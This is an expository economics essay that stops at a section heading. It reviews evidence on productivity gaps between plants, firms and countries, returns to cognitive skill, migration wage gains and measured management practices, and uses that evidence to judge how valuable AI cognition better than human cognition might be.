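# What productivity gaps between firms and countries say about the value of superior AI cognition

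## How productivity gaps are measured and why they bear on AI

Productivity is the output a firm or country gets from inputs such as labour, machines and materials. It varies widely. Within one narrow industry, some factories make two or three times as much as others from the same inputs, and the average income in the United States is more than 100 times that in South Sudan. Economists have spent decades asking why less productive firms and countries do not copy the leaders, since much of what the leaders do is described in textbooks or sold by consultants.

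People who expect great gains or great dangers from an AI that thinks better than humans usually assume that better thinking lets whoever has it produce more, invent more and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Data on productivity gaps offer a way to check that assumption.

### Two measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined.

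Suppose two chair factories each employ 100 people for the same hours, with the same machines and the same timber. One makes 1,000 chairs a week and the other makes 1,920. The better factory has 1.92 times the labour productivity and also 1.92 times the TFP. Now suppose the slower factory buys more machines and timber, and its output rises by exactly as much as those extra inputs normally add in that industry. Its labour productivity rises, but its TFP stays the same because it is no better at turning inputs into chairs.

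Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, writes this as Y = A × F(K, L, M). Y is output, F is a function of capital K, labour L and materials M, and A is TFP. To calculate A, a researcher divides output by a weighted product of the inputs:

TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by one percent. Researchers often estimate it from the input's share of total costs.

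### Gaps between factories

*Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson 2003) compares the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity within each of 443 industries, using data on roughly 200,000 plants from the 1977 US Census of Manufactures. The average gap in the natural logarithm of total factor productivity (TFP) was 0.651. This corresponds to a 90–10 ratio of e^0.651, or 1.92, so the plant at the 90th percentile made almost twice as much from the same measured inputs. The log gap in labour productivity was 1.417, or a little over 4 to 1, partly because some plants give each worker far more machinery.

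Syverson's ratio of 1.92 to 1 is at the conservative end of his estimates and uses input weights averaged over each industry. With each plant's own cost shares as weights, the log gap rises to 0.986, or about 2.7 to 1. Plant-level weights may be more accurate, since plants differ in technology, but they also make the estimate more sensitive to errors in plant records.

Newer figures are larger. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, found average 90–10 ratios of about 2.9 for TFP and 5.9 for output per hour in US manufacturing between 1997 and 2016. Some of the increase from 1977 comes from differences in method. They sorted plants into 86 broad industries, where Syverson used 443 narrow ones, and weighted their sample so that it also represented very small plants, many of which Syverson left out. The gap still grew slightly within a single consistent series,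 *A Joint Project* (2024) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, in which the TFP ratio between the 75th and 25th percentile plants rose from about 1.6 in 1987 to 1.7 in 2021. Hsieh and Klenow estimate wider gaps in China and India, with 90–10 TFP ratios above 5.

The gaps are also slow to close. According to Syverson, a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead over its industry after a year. At that rate, 8 to 33 percent of the lead would remain after five years, so it is less permanent than the word "persistent" suggests. But errors in any one year's records make plants' productivity appear to change more than it does, so the true persistence is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plant's state, size and age each accounted for no more than 1.4 percent of the productivity variation within industries.

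Less productive plants can survive when buyers cannot easily switch to a better one. Syverson gives the example of manufactured ice, which is much the same everywhere but costs a lot to haul, so an efficient plant cannot undercut an inefficient one several hundred miles away. Brands, specialised products and long customer relationships protect weak producers in the same way. Across the 443 industries, Syverson found that where buyers could switch suppliers more easily, the productivity gap was narrower and the median plant's TFP was higher. These are correlations, and a weak plant may well make its product distinctive to escape comparison. Either way, a firm with a two-to-one cost advantage gains sales but not the whole market, and the same would hold if its advantage came from AI.

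### Gaps between countries

For countries, economists use development accounting, which splits the income gap into a part due to capital and skills and a part due to TFP. Klenow (2024), in *Development Accounting*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the production function

Y = K^α × (A × h × L)^(1−α)

Here h is the skill of the average worker, which economists call human capital, and α, usually about a third, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. Dividing both sides by Y^α and taking the root gives output per unit of labour:

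Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × A

Klenow applied this to 117 countries in 2019. Income per head in the country at the 90th percentile was 12 times that at the 10th. Differences in how much people work contributed a factor of 1.1, capital 1.4, skills 1.7 and TFP 4.9. (The four multiply to a little under 13, so the split is approximate.)

Because the parts multiply, it makes sense to express their shares in logarithms. The log of 4.9 is 64 percent of the log of 12, the same share Klenow gets from a separate regression across all the countries.

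The same arithmetic applies to the United States and South Sudan. Zymek (2024), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, put the average South Sudanese income in 2023 at less than one percent of the average American one, adjusted for price differences, and attributed more than 66 percent of income disparities between countries to TFP. Zymek does not say whether that is a share of the logs, but it almost certainly is, since it is close to Klenow's 0.64. If TFP instead accounted for a factor of 66 out of 100, capital, skills and hours together would account for a factor of only 1.5, although they contribute about 2.6 to Klenow's much smaller 12-fold gap. As a log share, 66 percent of a 100-fold gap is a factor of 100^0.66, or about 21, which leaves a factor of a little under 5 for everything else.

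The 21 relies on Zymek's share, which describes countries in general and is not an estimate for South Sudan, whose economy has had its own troubles. The 21 is also defined differently from the 1.92 for factories. In Klenow's equation A sits inside the bracket, so it includes the effect of the extra capital that a more productive country accumulates. If Zymek's estimate follows that convention and α is a third, the 21 shrinks to about 8 on the factory definition.

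### What TFP may be hiding

Census records usually contain revenue and rarely contain quantities, so a plant that charges more looks as if it produces more. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, describes work with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger on products simple enough to count, including cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar. Plants that made more units per input tended to charge less, so revenue figures had understated how much plants differ in physical efficiency, and correcting for prices does not remove the gaps. The same work found that a shift in demand for a plant's product affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal shift in physical efficiency did.

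Input quality is a more serious problem, at least for countries. A researcher who counts hours worked without measuring workers' skill will record better workers as higher TFP. The usual correction infers skill from years of schooling and the wages that schooling earns, which misses differences in school quality and in what people learn on the job. In Klenow, more generous estimates of human capital raise its factor from 1.7 to as much as 5.1, which lowers TFP's from 4.9 to 1.6 and cuts TFP's share in logs from 64 percent to about 19 percent. Applying 19 percent to the 100-fold gap reduces the factor of 21 to 2.4. *Skilled labor productivity and cross-country income differences*, by Hendricks and Schoellman, attributes between one-half and three-fourths of income gaps to human capital. Caselli's *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences* (2004) had reported a consensus that efficiency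 mattered at least as much as capital, including human capital, so the dispute is large and unresolved.

Moving part of the gap from A (total factor productivity) to h (human capital) does not settle much about the value of thinking. Skill is partly cognitive, so the move may only change which of the two terms includes good judgement.

The last doubt is that TFP is a residual, whatever remains after a researcher has counted the inputs. Syverson and Zymek both call it a measure of our ignorance. It can reflect better technology and management, but also luck, monopoly, badly recorded machinery, or a tax system that keeps capital in the wrong firms. Zymek links high TFP to a healthy, well-trained workforce, capital and labour that flow to the best firms, and openness to trade, but adds that a large part of the gap between rich and poor countries remains unexplained.

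AI's effects will be hard to find in these accounts because they can appear in several components. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, splits growth in US labour productivity into better workers, more capital per worker and TFP. Comparing 2010–2019 with the years since 2023, Sytsma found that capital's contribution rose from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, while TFP improved only modestly. This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI. Sytsma also notes that when a firm spends heavily on retraining staff and reorganising work around a new model, accountants record much of that spending as a running cost. Measured productivity can therefore fall while the firm is preparing for a gain.

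### Two readings of the same gaps

If the gaps come mostly from decisions, such as which machine to repair first, whom to promote and how much timber to stock, then the ratios above indicate the value of better decisions. In that case, an AI that brought the 10th-percentile plant up to the 90th would nearly double its output with no new workers or machines, and one that did the same for a poor country could multiply its income several times. Whoever made the best decisions could pull far ahead of others.

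The opposite reading starts from the fact that the gaps last even though better methods are mostly not secret. According to a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, some technologies have reached most of the world, yet poor countries use them much less intensively than rich ones. If a plant manager could have learned of a better method years ago and the plant still does not use it, the cause is probably something other than ignorance, perhaps weak competition, untrained workers or a lack of bank loans for new machines. Extra intelligence would add little in such cases.

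Neither conclusion follows from the gaps alone. Persistence is not strong evidence for the second reading, because knowing of a method is different from knowing how to use it. Somebody has to work out how the method applies to a particular plant, with its own workers and an unreliable supplier, and then notice when people start to neglect it. That is cognitive work, and a manager who spends the day dealing with emergencies may have no time for it. A gap that lasts for this reason supports the first reading. However, some of what looks like superior decision-making in the TFP figures is surely the effect of a strong brand or a lucky location. The cleanest test is to give lagging firms better advice, change nothing else, and measure what happens to their output.

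### What kind of advantage, and over whom

"Better thinking" also covers three different advantages that an AI might have: quality, speed and quantity. With higher quality, it might find plans, predictions or inventions that others would not reach however long they tried. With greater speed, it might reach the same answers sooner. With greater quantity, thousands of competent copies might work at once. In the chair factory, a higher-quality AI could find a layout that no engineer has thought of. A faster one could replan the week's production a minute after a saw breaks, but the glue would still take just as long to dry. With enough copies, there could be a competent engineer beside every machine on every shift.

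Productivity gaps are mainly a guide to what a greater quantity of cognition might be worth. The plant at the 90th percentile already uses its methods, so a weaker plant could reach that level with enough competent attention in the right place, without superhuman insight. The gaps give no direct figure for the value of cognition better than the best that people have managed, because no factory in the sample has it.

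The same limit separates catching up with the frontier, meaning the best existing practice, from moving beyond it. Zymek distinguishes poor countries, which can gain by catching up, from rich ones, which already operate close to the frontier and depend on innovation. Even catching up is slow. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) estimates that poor countries have converged on rich ones at 0.8 percent a year since 2000, or 1.5 percent without sub-Saharan Africa, and disputes the view that changes in TFP drive the differences. At 0.8 percent a year, halving the income gap takes about 86 years.

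A rich country can be close to the frontier on average and still have many plants far below it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the US plant at the 99th percentile of its industry had about 2.4 times the TFP of the plant at the 90th. Between 1997 and 2016 this gap widened by about 40 log points, compared with 10 for the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles. Some of the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles may reflect pricing power or bad data. If even half of it is real, a plant at the 90th percentile could raise its output by half with the same inputs by copying existing practice.

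## How much of the gap human cognitive skill explains

Some firms and countries may be more productive because cleverer people work there. Economists can check this because armies, schools and international surveys have tested the reasoning of millions of people, and tax and payroll records show what many of them later earned. People who score higher tend to earn more, but the gain from higher skill looks much larger for a whole country than for one person or firm.

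### What one person gains

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a Survey of Adult Skills that tests numeracy and literacy and asks people about their pay. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues used the first round in *Returns to Skills around the World* and estimated that prime-age workers earn 18 percent more for each standard deviation of numeracy. (A person one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 percent of people.) The return was between 12 and 15 percent in the Nordic countries and 28 percent in the United States. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz used the 2022–2023 round and found 11 percent, or 7 percent after accounting for occupation. Part of the drop from 18 to 11 is probably because Lassébie and colleagues compared people with the same years of schooling, which leaves out the extra pay that numerate people get by staying in school longer.

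These returns are small next to the gaps between factories. The 90th and 10th percentiles of a bell curve are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so at 11 to 18 percent per standard deviation, a worker at the 90th percentile of numeracy earns 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one at the 10th. Syverson's most conservative productivity ratio for factories was 1.92. Average skill also differs less between factories than between individuals, because each factory employs a mix of people.

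Wages are an imperfect measure of output. Hanushek and colleagues found lower returns to skill in countries with more union members, stricter job protection and larger public sectors, all of which tend to compress pay. Lassébie and colleagues treat the wage return as a lower bound on the productivity gain. But both results are associations, and numerate people may also be more diligent or come from richer families.

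The wage return to skill also depends on the workplace and the economy. Lassébie and colleagues found that numeracy goes with a larger wage gain for workers who have more say over how they do their jobs and whose workplaces are more co-operative. In *Coping with Change* (2016), Hanushek and colleagues found higher returns in countries that had recently grown faster, which fits the idea that skill matters most when people have to adapt. If the same holds for AI, a capable system will be worth less following a script in a stagnant firm than working with some discretion in a changing one.

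These figures describe averages, but an AI that thinks better than people would be at the extreme, and researchers disagree about what happens there. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. The men took it at 18 or 19, and it covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, according to *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

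*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the exercise with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves look much alike for the bottom 90 percent of earners, but the Finnish curve then gets steeper. The average man in the top 1 percent of Finnish earners scored at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 points above the average man at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö found this even though Statistics Finland replaces the very highest wages with a lower figure, which should, if anything, flatten the curve. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied records of more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, which appears in the economics blog post *IQ matters more at the very top* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), top earners scored a full standard deviation above median earners, and the slope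 was again steepest at the top. Nobody has explained why Sweden differs, but the data weigh against a general plateau, since two of the three countries show none and their samples are much larger.

How clever top earners are is a different question from how much cleverness raises earnings. If luck or family decides who reaches the very highest salaries, the people there could have unremarkable scores even though ability raises earnings at every level. Terviö also sorted men by test score and found that average earnings rise with score across the whole range, slightly faster near the top. But men in the top 1 percent of scores earned wages in the national top 1 percent in only 11 percent of the years observed.

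A very high salary need not reflect high output either. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm used Swedish test data to study finance, where pay has risen extraordinarily. The data showed no sign that the industry's workers had become more talented, on average or at the top. Böhm concludes that they were earning rents, meaning income above what their skills would earn elsewhere.

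### What a firm gains from better people

Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, asked how much of the gap between firms would disappear if researchers measured workers properly. They linked government records on all Danish residents to the accounts of firms in eight industries, from furniture to advertising. When they simply counted workers, the 90–10 ratio of TFP averaged 3.27. (They measured output after subtracting materials, which makes gaps look larger than in Syverson's data.) They then replaced the number of workers, l, in the production function with

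l × q

where q is a quality score that depends on the workforce's schooling, experience, sex, and time in the firm and the industry. In the most detailed version they also used the firm's wage bill in place of l, on the theory that better workers cost more. The ratio fell to 2.68, or 18 percent.

More than four-fifths of the gap remained after adjusting for workers' skills. Skills did affect output. In the food industry, for example, the estimates imply that a firm whose workforce has ten more years of experience has 45 percent more effective labour, although Fox and Smeets warn against relying on any single coefficient. But firms with skilled staff are often not the firms with high TFP, so skill explained little of the gap. It explained about twice as much in services and publishing as in manufacturing. In machinery, the adjustment lowered the TFP ratio only from 3.02 to 2.77.

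The 18 percent probably overstates how much skilled staff contribute. Productive firms may share their profits through higher wages, and they may also attract better workers. In both cases, the calculation attributes some of the firm's own productivity to its staff. Schooling and experience miss some abilities, which biases the estimate downward. But when Fox and Smeets estimated each worker's ability from years of pay at different employers, that measure explained less of the variation in output than a headcount did.

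They also argue that any firm can hire better workers by paying the market wage, so the part of the gap that comes from staff quality is not really an advantage of the firm. They suspect that the rest comes from things that are hard to buy, such as managerial competence, business strategy or legal protection from competitors. By the same reasoning, an AI model that anyone can rent would not give a firm an advantage by itself. To pull ahead, a firm would need a model its rivals could not get, or a better way of using the same one.

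Measures of average staff quality could miss the effect of the chief executive, whose decisions affect the whole firm. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, calculated that if the best chief executive replaced the one ranked 250th, the firm's value would rise by 0.016 percent. For a firm worth $25 billion, that is $4 million. Yet the top-ranked chief executive earns over 500 percent more than the 250th.

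Gabaix and Landier did not observe talent. They inferred it from pay, using a model in which a chief executive of talent T adds C × S × T to a firm of value S, where C is a constant that converts talent into value. Because talent raises value by the same percentage in any firm, it is worth most in the largest, and firms that compete for executives end up with the best person running the biggest company. The extra pay for a slightly better executive then equals the extra value that person adds:

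change in pay = C × S × change in talent

Pay and firm value are public, so we can use them to estimate talent. When a firm is very valuable, a tiny difference in talent can justify a large difference in pay.

The result depends on the assumption that pay reflects what boards believe an executive is worth. If executives can set their own pay, as critics of corporate boards argue, the calculation overstates differences in talent. If boards cannot tell who is good, it understates them, because T in the model measures only the talent that a track record reveals, and real differences could be much larger. The model passed one later check. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that pay fell by 28 percent when firm values fell by 17 percent between 2007 and 2009, and rose by 22 percent when values recovered by 19 percent. That supports the link between pay and firm size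 but does not test the 0.016 percent figure. The comparison also covers only 250 people who already run very large companies, so it does not show what an executive far better than all of them could do.

Firms that hire rare technical talent show larger gains. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, identified about 2,000 of the most-cited AI scientists, traced some 22,000 of their students and postdocs in the United States, and matched them to listed American companies. They report TFP gains of 8 to 13 percent at firms that hire these graduates. The estimated elasticities are 0.062 to 0.13, which the paper describes as a 6.2 to 13 percent gain from doubling the number of such hires. Calculated exactly, those elasticities imply a gain of about 4 to 9 percent from a doubling, since 2^0.062 is about 1.04 and 2^0.13 is about 1.09.

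The hires may not have caused even that gain. The companies that recruit these graduates are larger, older, more profitable and spend more on research than others, and a company may recruit them because it expects to grow, as Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge. They compare each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms but not changes such as a new strategy or a better manager. They also note that earlier research by Babina and colleagues on firms' recruitment of AI workers found no significant effect on productivity growth. The graduates also bring unwritten know-how and professional contacts, so the gain, if it is real, is not due to intelligence alone.

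### What a country gains

Across countries, the apparent value of skill is much greater. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries' scores on decades of international maths and science tests with their growth in income per head from 1960 to 2000. One standard deviation in test scores was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth a year, which compounds over forty years to an income 2.2 times as high. Years of schooling and initial income alone explained about a quarter of the variation in growth, and adding test scores raised this to about three-quarters.

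The correlation could easily arise because growing countries can afford better schools, or because good government produces both growth and high scores. Most of the tests also took place late in the period whose growth they are supposed to explain. Hanushek and Woessmann tried several ways around these problems, including comparing immigrants to the United States from the same country. Those who had gone to school at home earned more if their home country's scores were high, while those who had gone to school in America showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that the tests measure something employers pay for. It does not establish that higher scores add 2 points to growth, because it only shows an effect on individual wages.

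More recent work compares people of different ages within countries. *Trends in International Assessments and Outcomes in Adulthood* finds that when a cohort's school maths scores are one standard deviation higher, its adult numeracy is only 0.3 standard deviations higher, and it has an extra year of education. School tests therefore seem to be a rather weak guide to a workforce's eventual skills. *Adult skills and productivity* (Andrews, Égert and de la Maisonneuve, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the differences between countries in industry-level labour productivity to adults' average skill, and at least another 12 percent to how well skilled people are matched to jobs and firms.

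The economist Garett Jones has made the strongest claim for national skill. *IQ in the Production Function* (2010), by Jones and Joel Schneider, finds that one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual. That is 16 percent per standard deviation (15 points), consistent with the survey data above. Comparing countries, Jones finds that one extra point in the national average goes with about 6 percent higher income, so a 15-point difference goes with 2.4 times the income. Because the national difference is so much larger than the individual one, Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that most of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Higher-scoring populations save more, which gives every worker more capital, and they may vote for better policies. They also co-operate more. Jones compared experiments at American universities with the repeated prisoner's dilemma,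 a game in which a player gains by cheating in a single round but both players do better over many rounds by co-operating. Students co-operated more at universities with higher admission-test scores.

Each of those channels is plausible, but the 6 percent includes the effect of anything that makes a country both rich and good at tests. Better nutrition, less disease and more schooling raise scores. Average IQ rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genes to be the cause. Some of the national return must therefore reflect wealth raising scores.

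The data are also poor. Much of this literature relies on national IQ figures that Richard Lynn, a psychologist who argued for inherited racial differences in intelligence, compiled with Tatu Vanhanen. Their 2002 dataset listed 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some samples were tiny or unsuitable. For example, the figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa and found an average of about 82, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's 70 or so, and objected that the pair had left out many higher-scoring samples without a consistent rule. Even 82 is doubtful as a measure of ability among people who may never have seen such a test. Jones can reply that school tests from proper national samples show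 a similar pattern, and they do for the countries that take part. But until recently few of the poorest countries did, and those countries account for much of the income gap.

### The same mind in a different economy

Migration is a cleaner test, because migrants take their skills and leave their country's capital and TFP behind. If poor countries were poor only because their workers lacked skills, a worker who moved to the United States would earn about the same as before. If skills made no difference, the worker's pay would rise by the whole gap in output per worker.

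Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett, in *The Place Premium* (2008), compared the wages of immigrants in the United States with those of workers of the same age, sex and schooling who had stayed in the home country. They estimated that moving multiplies wages by 2.7 for workers from Bolivia, the median of some forty countries, and by 8.4 for workers from Nigeria. People who leave may be more able or more driven than those who stay, in which case the comparison would overstate the gain from moving. Clemens and his co-authors adjusted for this selection in several ways, but they had no data on what the migrants had earned at home.

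Hendricks and Schoellman (2017), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, could. They used a survey of people who received permanent residence in the United States in 2003, which recorded wages from jobs before and after the move, and calculated

country's share = log(US wage ÷ home wage) / log(US output per worker ÷ home output per worker)

For immigrants from countries with less than a quarter of American output per worker, country accounted for an average of 38 percent of the log gap in output per worker, and human capital for the other 62 percent. If the home country produces a tenth as much per worker as the United States, a 38 percent share means that the migrant's wage rises by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, out of a possible 10. In the published version, Hendricks and Schoellman (2018) attribute 40 percent to country and 60 percent to human capital, and report that wages typically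 rise two- to threefold. This is close to the median gain that Clemens and co-authors found, so the two studies differ mainly in whether they call the gain large.

Comparing the same person's wages before and after migration removes the usual selection problem, but some complications remain. Less educated migrants gained more, probably because their kind of labour is scarcer in America, and allowing for this puts the human capital share between one-half and two-thirds. Many immigrants also take worse jobs than they had at home, so their American wages may understate their skills. Correcting for that lowers the share to about half. People may also migrate because they expect unusually large gains, in which case the true share is higher. Studies of visa lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who goes, and Hendricks and Schoellman report that the wage gains in those studies are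 typically similar to the ones they find.

### One smarter agent and a smarter population

If wages rise 18 percent per standard deviation of cognitive skill, a single agent four standard deviations above average (about one person in 30,000) would earn 1.9 times the average wage, provided its surroundings stay the same. This extrapolates well beyond the data, and the Finnish curve suggests that the true figure may be higher. Wages also leave out most of the benefit inventors bring to other people. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patent filings by Aghion and colleagues, which found that about 7 percent of men with the highest visuospatial scores were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median. An AI that mainly invented things could therefore be worth far more to the world than to its owner.

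The numbers are larger for a whole population. If human capital accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the gap between the United States and the country with a tenth of its output per worker, giving everyone there the skills of the average American would alone multiply output per worker by 3.2 to 4. That is a ceiling on the value of cognitive skill, because human capital also includes health, work experience and language. At the individual wage return, even a difference of two standard deviations in average test scores would be worth only a factor of 1.4. Either most of the human capital effect comes from something other than reasoning ability, or reasoning ability is worth much more when everyone has it, as Jones believes. Migration data can't show which is true, because any benefit a migrant gets from having clever neighbours starts on arrival, and the calculation counts it as part of the country's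 share.

Thousands of copies of a capable AI would be more like a smarter population than a smarter employee, so the larger figures are the better guide to what they could add. But some of Jones's channels would be missing, since the copies would not save for retirement or vote. The copies would also face the same country-specific obstacles as everyone else. In the example, those obstacles hold output per worker to between a third and two-fifths of the American level even after everyone has American skills.

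## Management practices as a measured cause of productivity gaps

Fox and Smeets suspected that managers explained part of the productivity gap between firms that workers' skills did not explain. They could not test this, because payroll and accounting records do not show how managers run a firm. Since 2004, economists have measured this directly by interviewing factory managers for the World Management Survey. Using the results, *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that management accounts for about 30 percent of the TFP gap between the United States and other countries.

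### How the survey scores a factory

An interviewer telephones a plant manager, talks for about 45 minutes and scores 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Some practices concern monitoring, such as how often the plant tracks its output and how it uses the figures. Others concern targets, or how the firm pays, promotes and dismisses people. A firm scores higher on promotion if it promotes people for ability and effort rather than length of service.

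Interviewers do not tell managers that they are being scored, because managers who knew might exaggerate. They ask open questions and press for examples. For instance, they ask how the plant monitors production, rather than whether it does so every day, and then whether a visitor to the factory floor could tell how each worker was doing. Interviewers might also score a firm generously if they knew it was successful, so they get only its name, telephone number and industry, and the sample consists of firms with 50 to 5,000 workers, which the business press rarely covers. Performance data come separately, from company accounts.

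About 41 percent of the firms took part, and firms with better results were no more likely to take part than others. To see how noisy the scores were, a second interviewer called a different plant manager in 222 of the firms, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.51. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between plants, but a single interview is clearly a rough measure.

By 2014 the survey had covered 11,383 firms in 34 countries. The United States had the highest average management score, followed by countries such as Germany, Japan and Sweden. Southern Europe scored lower, then Brazil, China and India, and the low-income countries, mostly African, came last. But country accounted for only 13 percent of the variation between firms, and industry for another 10 percent. The other 77 percent was between firms in the same country and industry. India and Brazil have low averages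 partly because they have many more firms that score 2 or less. Subsidiaries of foreign multinationals score well in almost every country, so local workers and laws do not make the practices impossible.

### Management as capital

Bloom and colleagues treat management as a kind of capital, like a machine that the firm has to buy and maintain. A firm's revenue is

revenue = A × K^a × L^b × M^c

where M is its stock of management and A, K and L are efficiency, other capital and labour. The stock changes from year to year:

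M this year = (1 − δ) × M last year + new investment

Here δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Investment might mean hiring consultants or holding regular meetings about defects. It cannot be negative, because a firm cannot sell its management practices as it can sell equipment. The cost of changing rises with the square of the change, so changing quickly costs more than changing slowly.

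To estimate δ and the costs of change, Bloom and colleagues simulated thousands of firms and adjusted the model until management, machinery and TFP varied over five years as much as they do in real firms. They estimated that management wears out at 12.9 percent a year, so a firm that stopped investing in it would lose half its stock in about five years. One plausible reason is turnover among plant managers, who stay in the post for 6.4 years on average. Management is also slightly harder to change than machinery. Firms do change, though, since an earlier draft of the paper (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen 2012) found that only 52 percent of the firms scoring in the bottom fifth in 2006 were still there three years later. Noise in the scores probably accounts for some of the movement.

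Many economists who study organisations hold a rival view, which Bloom and colleagues call management by design. On this view no style is better on average, and each firm picks the one that suits its circumstances. Promotion by seniority might be right for a firm where staff would otherwise spend their time lobbying the boss. In the simplest version, output peaks at some management score and falls on either side of it. Firms in more competitive markets would then have no reason to score higher.

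The data fit the capital model better. Sales and TFP rise steadily with the score, with no peak in the middle. Scores are higher in more competitive industries, and older plants score higher than young ones, as we would expect if badly managed plants close. In another draft, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2013) also found that firms already scoring above the average for their industry and country did not do worse by scoring higher still. An extra point went with about the same increase in productivity and profits above the average as below it.

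Circumstances do matter for the mix of practices. Industries with a lot of machinery do relatively better on monitoring and targets, and those that spend heavily on research do relatively better on managing people. Bloom and colleagues also say that the rival model is very simple, and the choice of questions favours their own. In *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues explain that they left out innovation, marketing and finance because they did not feel able to judge which practices in those areas were better on average. A survey limited to practices that experts already agree on will tend to find that using more of them is better.

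### The share of the TFP gap

To turn scores into a share of the TFP gap, Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's score by its employment, measure how far a country's average falls short of the American one, and calculate

share = (shortfall in standard deviations × 10 percent) / TFP gap

Greece was 1.3 standard deviations behind, which is worth 13 percent of TFP, or about a third of its 37.5 percent gap.

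The average share of the gap attributed to management changed much less between versions than the abstracts suggest. According to the abstracts of the 2012 and 2013 drafts, management could account for up to half of the gap, but that was the maximum. In the 2012 draft the share ranged from 6 percent for Japan to 48 percent for Portugal and averaged just under 30 percent. The 2013 draft put the average at a quarter. *The New Empirical Economics of Management*, a 2014 review of the field by Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, also reported about a quarter. The 2016 paper, which covered more countries, reported an average of 30 percent and a maximum of 52 percent, for France.

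All of these versions that report their calculations assume that a one-standard-deviation improvement in management raises TFP by 10 percent. The figure comes from an experiment in Indian textile mills, and a statistical estimate from the survey's own data is almost the same. If the true effect were 5 percent, every share would halve. Other choices also affect the results, and the average share ranged from 20 to 50 percent in the 2016 paper's checks.

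Management accounts for the smallest share of the TFP gap with the United States where that gap is largest: 6 percent for Zambia, 10 percent for Ghana and 12 percent for Tanzania. Under the formula, a country three standard deviations behind in management would raise its TFP by about a third by catching up, but the TFP of rich and poor countries differs several-fold. Management can still be a big part of why France trails the United States.

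Within countries, the firm at the 90th percentile of management is 2.55 standard deviations ahead of the firm at the 10th. Counting each standard deviation as 10 percent higher TFP, Bloom and colleagues calculate that this difference accounts for 28 percent of the American gap in TFP, and for an average of 19 percent in other countries with suitable data. The American figure comes from dividing one percentage by another, although percentage differences should compound. In logarithms, management accounts for 37 percent of the 1.92-to-1 gap that Syverson measured, but only 23 percent of the 2.9-to-1 gap that Cunningham and colleagues found in newer data. Estimates from a fifth to a little over a third are defensible.

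### Plants with the same owner

The US Census Bureau has run a larger survey, which plants were legally required to answer. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, analysed the 2010 and 2015 waves, each covering about 35,000 manufacturing plants. Managers answered 16 multiple-choice questions modelled on the World Management Survey, which gave each plant a score from 0 to 1. In 2010, 18 percent of plants scored at least 0.75 and 27 percent scored below 0.5.

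The difference in management between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles accounted for 22 percent of the gap in labour productivity and 18 percent of the gap in TFP. Research spending also accounted for 22 percent of the labour productivity gap, the share of employees with degrees for 16 percent and information technology for 12 percent. These shares overlap because well-managed firms also tend to hire graduates and do research. Estimated jointly, the four factors account for 44 percent of the gap, and the coefficients imply that management and research contribute about 15 points each, information technology 9 and degrees only 4. Most of the apparent effect of an educated workforce therefore comes from other things that firms with educated workers do.

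The Census Bureau mistakenly sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second person filled in the form. Bloom and colleagues compared the two sets of answers and concluded that 45 percent of the variation in management scores was measurement error. Random error weakens a correlation, so the 22 percent figure probably understates how closely management and productivity are related.

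After removing the noise, they found that 42 percent of the variation in management among plants in multi-plant firms was between plants of the same firm. The figure was about 10 percent in firms with two plants and about 65 percent in firms with 150 or more. Much of this is because big firms operate in many industries and places, but 19 percent remains after allowing for industry and location, even though these plants have the same owner and could learn about each other's practices by telephone.

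### What goes with better management

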